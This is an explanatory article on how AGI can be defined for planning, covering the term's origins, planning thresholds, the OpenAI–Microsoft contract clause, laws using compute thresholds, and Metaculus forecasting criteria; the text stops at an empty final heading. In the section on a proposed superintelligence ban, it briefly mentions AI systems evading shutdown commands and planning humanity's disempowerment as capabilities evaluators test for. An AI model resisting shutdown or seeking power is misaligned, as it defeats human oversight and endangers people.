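# How to define the arrival of artificial general intelligence for planning purposes

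## What AGI means and what a planner needs from a definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Historically, most AI programs did one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. An AGI would handle most of the problems a person can, including ones its builders never considered. Beyond this broad idea, researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about which tasks count, which people set the standard, and whether a system must be at work in the economy or only capable of the work.

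The argument matters to anyone whose plans depend on when AGI arrives. A government may want safety rules in force before then, and a company may have signed a contract whose terms change when it happens. Both need a way to tell whether AGI has arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes wargames from 2024 in which the players gave very different policy advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

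### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. The paper is mainly about the arms races that self-replicating molecular factories might set off, and AI appears late in it as another technology that could do the same. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do nearly any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. They need not be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud cared about whether a machine could replace a person in work such as running a mine or planning a battle, and expected real systems to develop in unusual ways and bypass human equivalence.

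Shane Legg, an AI researcher now at Google DeepMind, later came up with the same phrase independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, and that Legg suggested the phrase in reply to an email asking friends for something better. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, dates the coinage to 2001. Goertzel was lukewarm about the term and complained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that it lacked pizazz, but the alternatives were worse. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used, implied that everybody else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for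 a claim about whether machines have minds.

The book's own definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, covers systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that solve varied, complex problems and learn to solve new ones. Unlike Gubrud's, it does not compare machines with people. A machine that ran a factory flawlessly without understanding itself could be an AGI under Gubrud's definition but not under Goertzel and Pennachin's, so the term had two meanings before it was widely known.

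### Why one word covers several things

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up breadth and level of ability. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026), Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn by predicting text), which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, uses breadth as the test and holds that AGI arrived with the language models. He also observes that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. Two people using these different definitions could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

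People also confuse capability with effect. Some forecasters prefer the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A highly capable system kept in a laboratory would not have that effect, while a collection of narrow systems might, even if none of them were general. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) also distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to a person's, from human-level intelligence, which only has to perform as well as a person. A planner can usually ignore whether a machine's processes are human-like, since it can do the same work by other means.

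More test results won't settle the disagreement over what counts as AGI. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. The same paper compares "intelligence" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, a term of approval with many parts that rivals apply in their own favour while knowing that others apply it differently. In 1950 Alan Turing avoided the problem by replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game that has an observable result. A planner similarly has to replace the question of whether a system is AGI with one that observation can answer.

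### Concept, criterion and threshold

A conceptual definition states what a thing is, whether or not anyone can check for it at a given time. For example, a hydrologist might define a flood as water covering land that is normally dry. An operational criterion is an observable condition that stands in for the concept. A town engineer who has to record whether a flood occurred counts any river gauge reading above five metres at the bridge.

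The mayor needs to know when to order an evacuation. If an evacuation takes five hours and the river rises 20 centimetres an hour in a bad storm, the mayor has to give the order at four metres, a metre below flood level. The four-metre mark is a planning threshold, which is an operational criterion tied to a decision, in this case the order to evacuate. The five hours between the mark and the flood are the lead time.

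The mark will sometimes fail. It gives a false alarm when the town evacuates and the river peaks at a harmless 4.3 metres. A miss occurs when the warning comes too late, for example because a dam breaks upstream and the water rises twice as fast, catching people on the road. Lowering the mark means fewer misses but more false alarms, and a better definition from the hydrologist would not help the mayor choose. Planners can likewise set a threshold for AI well short of anything a philosopher would call general intelligence, without waiting for philosophers to agree.

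### Whether "human-level" has a fixed meaning

Many definitions of AGI measure AI against people. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this cannot work because people differ too much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools for "the level of a human" to specify a single standard. Majumdar adds that people aren't general in any formal sense either, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine, and do well mostly where their surroundings have prepared them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a definition aimed only at matching humanity cannot be called general.

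Majumdar then builds a formally coherent definition, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). System A counts as AGI only relative to a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that fixes how often each task comes up, a performance measure Π, and a budget B of computing, time and tools. Without these indexes, "A is AGI" is neither true nor false. One condition, for breadth, requires the system to score at least θ with probability at least 1 − δ on tasks drawn according to μ.

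The proof applies to any system that does better at some tasks than others. If the pass mark lies between its scores on two tasks, the system passes when all the weight is on the task it does better and fails when all the weight is on the other. Majumdar concludes that a forecast of AGI by some year, with no tasks specified, is a category error.

The paper also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can turn a pass into a fail, but its proof requires a change larger than δ, the failure rate that the definition tolerates. Suppose the rule allows failure on 10% of tasks and a system fails on 4%. Roughly 6% of the workload would have to shift to tasks the system cannot do before it failed the test. A small shift could still reverse a narrow pass, and a planner can guard against this by requiring a margin. Majumdar also proves that no computer program could certify every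 case correctly, but this doesn't prevent a planner from testing a sample of tasks and reporting the uncertainty.

The best reply is that planning doesn't need an absolute reference point. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) accept that "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark (the fixed set of tasks used for comparison) and on which people took it, but they still want to use people as the reference. They point out that the metre began as a matter of consensus. They propose scales anchored to the world's population. With a base of ten, one band contains the tasks that between 1% and 10% of people could do, and the next contains those that between 0.1% and 1% could do. They use language models to extrapolate to the world's population from narrower samples, which is a slight concern because the scales are meant to measure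 AI.

Burnell and colleagues measure a system against a stipulated comparison class, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That choice is debatable, but anyone can check a result against it. Majumdar's argument doesn't defeat it, because the indexed definition requires a stated group, task list and budget. The argument does succeed against the unqualified claim that AGI has arrived.

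### What a threshold has to settle

The choice of comparison group alone can shift the arrival date considerably. The definitions that Sarma and colleagues list include one that sets the bar at a typical human and another that sets it at the best professionals in virtually every cognitive task. A definition also needs to specify the tasks. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work" without specifying what qualifies or how much is "most". The conditions under which the tasks are performed matter too. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats parity in coding or translation as evidence of specialised competence under well-defined conditions, whereas human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict and information is partial.

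The definition also has to specify cost and speed. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. A system that costs more to run than a worker's wage could pass every test of ability and still replace no workers. The definition must state the required reliability too, because the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task. A system that succeeds half the time may be good enough as an assistant if somebody checks its work, but it would be useless running unsupervised.

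A planner setting a threshold also has to decide what counts as one system. AI products now consist of a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act. Burnell and colleagues would test the two together, though they concede that the same model then looks more intelligent in a better harness, as a person might with a calculator. The planner must also decide whether a dozen specialised systems add up to one AGI. They might as well for a ministry worried about jobs, but they don't for an agency worried about a single system acting on its own.

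Somebody has to judge whether a system meets the definition, and the developer, who sees the evidence first, also has the most at stake. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed had not known this, and it was disclosed on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Burnell and colleagues recommend secret test questions and an outside auditor, which together would remove much of the difficulty.

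Finally, meeting the criterion has to lead to some action. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic trip wires because AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone dramatically changed policy. This is weaker evidence against trip wires than it seems, because governments had not tied decisions to most of those milestones. Sarma and colleagues also recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI becoming able to complete multiweek software projects by itself. Requiring a named official to reopen the plan when the criterion is met is a modest commitment, but it is enough to make the criterion a threshold.

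### Capability, deployment and impact

AGI can arrive in three stages: capability (what a system can do), deployment (what people use it for), and impact (what changes in the world as a result). Computer scientists tend to forecast capability and economists tend to forecast impact, so, in an example from Sarma and colleagues, "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" could both turn out right. The gaps between the stages are hard to predict. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to show across whole sectors. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but such fast adoption is little evidence of how soon the economy will change.

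The stage to watch depends on the plan. A security agency has to watch capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, which may be well before its developer releases it. A labour ministry can wait for measured job losses before paying benefits, but it has to start building the benefit system earlier, because the legislation and administration take years.

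The harms from error differ in the same way. After a miss, dangerous capabilities may spread without safeguards. A false alarm can impose compliance costs on small firms that large ones absorb easily, and can discourage an unknowable amount of research. Sarma and colleagues argue against assuming that being late is always worse, because that reasoning, taken far enough, justifies almost any precaution.

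AI systems complicate this because their abilities are jagged, with some far above the human level and others far below it. Romero and colleagues find, for example, that current AI compares better with people in knowledge than in other abilities. A system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains in the other 20%. If a definition requires every ability, AGI arrives only when the system's weakest ability meets the standard. Its strongest abilities may be dangerous before then. A system with a poor memory and an expert's skill at breaking into computers would fail many definitions of AGI and still be an emergency for the people who defend the power grid.

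### Four families of criteria

The criteria in use fall into four families. Capability criteria compare a system with a stated group of people on tests of mental ability. Economic criteria concern whether AI could do paid jobs, or whether it has already taken them over and changed the economy, including its growth. Autonomy criteria measure how long and how independently a system works, up to the point where it carries out AI research itself. Physical criteria require a system to act in the material world, usually through a robot. Some planners also track inputs, especially the computing power used in training. Computing power may be easier to observe than ability, but it is a crude guide to ability, and developers can deliberately stay just under a limit.

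## AGI in a contract and in law

From 2019 to 2026, a contract between OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest outside investor, made commercial rights worth billions of dollars depend on whether AGI had arrived. Few other organisations have tied so much money to the term. The two companies changed the test for AGI in 2023, changed who would decide whether it had been met in 2025, and replaced both with fixed dates in 2026. Much of what the public knows about the terms comes from leaks and a lawsuit.

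### The charter and the 2019 licence

The wording comes from OpenAI's charter of April 2018, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition was part of a mission statement, and no payment depended on it. OpenAI also promised that if another project that took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This trigger is closer to a planning threshold than the definition is, because it leaves lead time. But the charter didn't say who would estimate the odds, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

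In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that licences would pay for the work on AGI and that OpenAI was not obliged to license any given technology. The deal excluded AGI itself. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the exclusion was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company.

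Brockman's announcement of the deal described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person (OpenAI, 2019). A system with the knowledge of a hundred professors that needed constant supervision would meet this description but not the charter's. A workforce of dependable AI bookkeepers, call-centre agents and drivers might meet only the charter's.

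The contract's definition of AGI followed the charter's. The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter used the plural, "systems". If a court had read the singular literally, a collection of specialised products that together did most paid work might not have counted as AGI.

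Like the charter, the contract did not specify what evidence would meet the definition. *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary in The Daily Star, asks whether anyone could measure this before deploying the system, or in places where law or ethics slowed its use. The arrangement did specify who would decide. Under OpenAI's account of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), "the board determines when we've attained AGI", and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms cover only pre-AGI technology. A vote by the nonprofit's board could therefore have denied Microsoft access to OpenAI's most valuable technology.

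Microsoft had the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, and although it had no seat on the board that could make one, it had a say in who joined that board. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who returned within a week under a new board. In text messages included in court filings that GeekWire examined, Altman ran candidates for the new board past Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott. Scott replied "Strong strong no" to one candidate.

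### The profit test

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the companies added a financial test for AGI. They did not disclose it, but in December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

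The number makes sense as a commercial term, though it looks odd in a definition of intelligence. In 2019 OpenAI had capped what its investors could earn. Once they had received the full amount, they had no further claim on profits, and losing access to the technology would hurt them less. The profit test stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI and cutting off that access before its investors had been paid in full. The cap was also a long way off. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, described it in a 2019 email quoted by GeekWire as "larger than 90% of public companies".

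According to The Decoder's later account of reporting by The Information, the companies called the new condition "Sufficient AGI", and Microsoft's part of the total was $92 billion at the time. OpenAI's board would still decide whether its AI met the condition, but Microsoft had to approve the method. Landymore writes in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* that a finding of sufficient AGI would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and let OpenAI sell through rival cloud companies.

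The reports disagree about whether OpenAI had to earn the $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes systems that must generate the returns, while Landymore and the passage in Willison describe systems that only need to be capable of generating them. Auditors can check profits already earned, with little room for dispute, but a claim that systems could earn $100 billion is a forecast that depends on prices, customers, running costs and competitors. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so its board would have had to argue from projections. Approval of the method probably mattered more to Microsoft than the figure.

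Even the stricter version would measure business success. Microsoft made about $102 billion in net income in the year to June 2025, mostly by selling software and cloud services. A company could also meet the test by selling advertisements in a popular chatbot. The test could also miss a real AGI. A laboratory might keep its best system for internal research and sell nothing, or three laboratories might reach AGI in the same year and competition might push the price down to the cost of electricity.

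The figure also moved for reasons unrelated to AI. According to evidence at the Musk trial, reported by California Insider, Microsoft's $92 billion target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. Without inflation, four 20% increases would bring it to about $191 billion. If the AGI test followed the investors' entitlement, as the reports suggest, the same system could have passed before those increases and failed after them.

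### The dispute of 2025 and the expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to convert its profit-making arm into a more conventional company, and it needed Microsoft's consent. According to filings that GeekWire examined, the 2019 deal required major decisions to be approved by investors who had put in a majority of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85%. Microsoft used this veto to press for an end to the AGI clause.

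Altman was suggesting that AGI was close. Nadella called self-declared milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% annual growth in the world economy as the real test. Each executive's view of how close AGI was matched his company's interest in the contract. This doesn't prove bad faith, since Altman had talked about AGI this way for years. But planners should expect the same pattern wherever declaring AGI would cost one side money and save the other side money.

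Landymore, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the release of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. This seems unlikely to have satisfied the contract, because the definition required most economically valuable work and programming, though well paid, is one occupation. Microsoft could have sued, and a court would have had to interpret a phrase that neither company had made precise. Some Microsoft executives had considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the beginning, but the company accepted it in 2019 because it was so far behind in AI. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with artificial superintelligence, which would have raised the threshold without making it easier to tell when it had been met.

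The companies settled in October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights, including the right to host OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived, and now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI.

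Less therefore depended on the word "AGI" than before. Microsoft also held about 27% of the restructured company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion (Fortune, 2025). This slightly reduced the conflict between the two companies' interests, because for every dollar that a declaration of AGI saved OpenAI, Microsoft would lose a dollar of income but regain about 27 cents in the value of its shares.

The panel addressed one defect of the 2019 clause, which let OpenAI both benefit from a declaration of AGI and rule on it. This protected Microsoft if OpenAI declared AGI before building it. But under the published terms, the process began only when OpenAI made a declaration, so if OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, neither the panel nor Microsoft had an evident way to raise the matter.

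Outsiders also could not tell how the panel would decide. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies named no members, gave no criteria and did not publish the definition. Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they shared neither a definition nor a timeline. The Decoder also notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the deal. Independent judges are valuable when they have a rule to apply. Without one, the companies' argument over what AGI means would have carried over into the choice of panel members and then into the panel itself.

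One provision in the same agreement avoided the problem of deciding whether AGI had arrived by limiting computing power, which engineers can measure. Microsoft won the right to pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, the limits would apply to its models. OpenAI described those limits as "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models and gave no figure.

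In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's chief rival in cloud computing. To reassure investors and customers, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether AGI had arrived were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The public had not seen that definition. The 2019 contract has since been released at trial, but the definition in force in February 2026 is still unclear, because the companies' announcements did not say whether the 2025 agreement kept the old wording or the profit test.

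### Why the companies ended up with dates

The statement held for two months, until the companies announced new terms on 27 April 2026. OpenAI had planned to offer products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft feared that this would breach their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Under the new terms, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own sales.

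Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman has since said that AGI is no longer a contractual trigger. The announcement left out the percentage and the cap, but AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* puts them at 20% and $38 billion. At those figures, payments would end once OpenAI had taken in $190 billion of revenue, which accountants can check, or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

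Both companies made concessions to get this certainty. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI, and in exchange it got the cap and the freedom to sell on any cloud. Microsoft lost its exclusivity but gained an income that no declaration could cut off. The certainty was also attractive to OpenAI because it was considering selling shares to the public. Investors can value payments that end in 2030 more easily than payments that end when an unnamed panel applies an unpublished definition, which would require them to guess about both the technology and the panel.

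Dates suited OpenAI and Microsoft because, by 2026, they were mainly dividing money. The dates do not serve the purpose of the original 2019 clause, which would have kept a system able to do most of the world's paid work under the control of a nonprofit. If OpenAI builds such a system in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to it for the next four years. OpenAI's stated priorities had also shifted by 2026. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles that give AGI less weight than the 2018 charter did. A safety agency could not rely on dates in the same way, because the danger it prepares for depends on what a system can do and may come well before or after any date in a contract.

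### How American lawmakers define AGI and superintelligence

American law now uses the term "artificial general intelligence" without defining it. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, orders the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The act took effect on 18 December 2025 as Public Law 119-60. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must write policy for systems more advanced than any in existence, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also study which technologies could lead to AGI, whether adversaries are pursuing it, and how people could override such systems.

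The section ends with definitions of two terms, "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". It defines the first by reference to a 2018 statute, whose definition covers any system that learns from experience and improves when exposed to data. That includes spam filters, so the definition doesn't distinguish AGI from other AI.

The omission does little immediate harm, because every duty in the section has a date. The department had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, the committee must meet at least every three months, its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the section expires at the end of 2027. None of these duties requires anyone to decide whether AGI has arrived, and no one faces prison for deciding wrongly. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count the committee among the act's most notable provisions on AI. Its members include senior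 officers of all the main services, and if each has a different idea of AGI, their forecasts and budgets will be inconsistent. They are free to adopt a working definition, and outsiders will be able to see whether they did, because the law requires the department to publish the unclassified part of the report.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, is much more ambitious. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had rules in place, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". With penalties this severe, developers have to be able to tell from the definition in advance what is illegal.

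The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described artificial superintelligence in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead uses "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also uses "exceeds".

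The difference is large because many researchers would call a system AGI if it only matched people over a broad range of tasks, so the summary's wording would in effect ban AGI. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that the leading models of late 2026 already meet that definition, since they match people at programming, translation, mathematics and much else, and "a broad range" need not include every task. "Most domains" is a stricter requirement, but it raises the same questions as "most economically valuable work" did in the OpenAI contract. Neither version specifies which people set the human standard or how to count domains.

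The definition's alternative branch covers any system capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government, regardless of how the system compares with people. This branch is much closer to what worries the bill's supporters, and a system with very uneven abilities could meet it while failing the other branch. It is also hard to test for. Evaluators can check components, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or evade a shutdown command, but nobody can test the whole capability, and experts disagree about which components would together be sufficient.

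The bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, which are meant to catch dangerous systems before they become superintelligent. In November 2026 the magazine Reason criticised this approach under a headline claiming that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The sponsors' press release lends the criticism some support. In it, they list AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans among the capabilities that the bill would halt immediately, but they also warn that existing models can already automate research to build smarter AI.

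Covering existing systems may be intentional, since the sponsors want a pause now. But a definition that existing systems already meet gives officials no warning and can't help them decide when to act. If the precursor traits are common in products that millions of people use, the bill works as an immediate halt, and Congress would have to judge it as one.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

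### Training compute as a stand-in

Other lawmakers have avoided both words. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that show significant generality and can competently perform many different tasks. This definition doesn't require a comparison with people. Providers have heavier duties if their model poses "systemic risk". A model is put in this category mainly if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances.

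Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act adds a presumption. A model counts as having such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total for a training run is its training compute. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

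Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives about 3.8 × 10^25, almost four times the European threshold.

Compute has a great advantage for planners because a developer has to choose both numbers before training begins, months before there is a finished model to test. The AI Act uses this lead time by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. An inspector can also check the figure independently from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

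The presumption is only a first filter. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other evidence, such as its test results or number of users. Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

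California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. Llama 3.1 405B falls well short of it. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The legislatures that chose 10^25 and 10^26 were deciding how many companies to regulate, and neither claimed to know where general intelligence begins.

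Compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, and the relationship between them keeps changing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that requires 10^26 operations today would require 10^25 in a little over two years, and a model with that ability could fall below California's threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on some of the ability using a fraction of the compute.

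A model can also improve after training, with no change in training compute. It can do better on a hard problem if it has more time to reason, and a better harness can turn a chatbot into an agent that works for hours. Both thresholds can miss dangerous narrow systems. A model trained only on biological data may stay far below them and still help someone design a pathogen.

These weaknesses matter less when the law only requires paperwork. A company that California regulates unnecessarily has to write some documents, but a company that a criminal ban covers by mistake would have to destroy its product. Both laws also provide for their thresholds becoming outdated. The Commission can amend the European threshold without new legislation, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update its definitions.

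## AGI in forecasting questions, bets and surveys

Forecasters have to define AGI more precisely than the lawmakers did, because they eventually have to score predictions. Forecasting questions and bets therefore come with resolution criteria, the written rules for settling them. Surveys have no such rules because nobody scores the answers, but their wording matters just as much. In one large survey of AI researchers, two similar questions produced dates 69 years apart.

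### Metaculus's two questions

Many of the AGI dates in circulation come from two questions on Metaculus, a website where users predict events, revise their predictions as news comes in and earn points for accuracy. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, which opened in January 2020, set four tests:

- The system reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges chat with people and machines and try to tell them apart. The standard is the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former annual contest for chatbots.
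- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande. These questions turn on an ambiguous word. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages.
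- It learns the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The rules describe all four as easy for a typical college-educated person, although by definition three-quarters of students fall short of the SAT mark. An early version also allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Metaculus later dropped that clause, because a developer training on much of the public internet could hardly have shown that it complied. The title also became more modest and now refers only to "weakly general" AI (Anthony, 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*).

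A single system has to pass all four tests. The rules count it as unified if it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays the Atari game. This rules out four specialised programs bundled together, but it may not rule out a narrow system with four skills. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a developer who trains GPT-5 further on SAT problems, Winogrande questions and the Atari game. The resulting single network could handle every task and talk about them all, but it would be no more general than before, and probably worse at unrelated tasks.

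To settle the question, someone has to demonstrate such a system, or its developer has to state confidently and credibly that it could pass. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is the day the system's abilities first became public, so Metaculus can backdate the answer.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) opened in August of the same year and has much harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio as well as text, in which judges try to unmask the machine with difficult questions. It must also assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, it needs at least 75% in each of 57 subjects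 and 90% on average. It must also solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt. Manifold, a site where users bet play money, has a question with the same title and criteria.

The rules here require only that "at least some humans" could meet each condition. Few people would score 75% in law, medicine and abstract algebra alike, so hardly anyone could meet all the conditions. The system is therefore compared with a group of specialists, although the title suggests something more like a single able person.

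### How one slow condition sets the date

Both questions join their conditions with "and". If a system meets the four conditions at times t₁ to t₄, the arrival date is the latest of the four:

arrival = max(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that one system will be able to pass by the end of 2027 at 98% for each of the conversation, language and mathematics tests, and at 50% for the video game. If the four are independent, the chance of all of them is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.5, or about 47%. Making the first three certain would raise this only to 50%, while raising the game to 98% would raise it to 92%. Nearly all the uncertainty in this forecast of general intelligence therefore comes from one Atari game.

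Requiring every condition to be met also makes the date later when no condition is far behind the others. If four independent conditions each have a 50% chance of being met by 2028, the chance that all four are met by then is about 6%. Each would need a chance of about 84% for the combined chance to reach 50%. Abilities tend to improve together, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

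In the harder question, the model car condition will probably be the slowest to meet, because it needs a robot with dexterous hands. A ministry preparing for changes to office jobs could see them happen several years before that question closed. The MMLU condition could also cause delay because the test itself contains errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked. A system that knew the right answers might score below 75% in virology because the answer key is wrong, and that alone could stop it from qualifying unless the judges made an exception.

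### Why the weak question is still open

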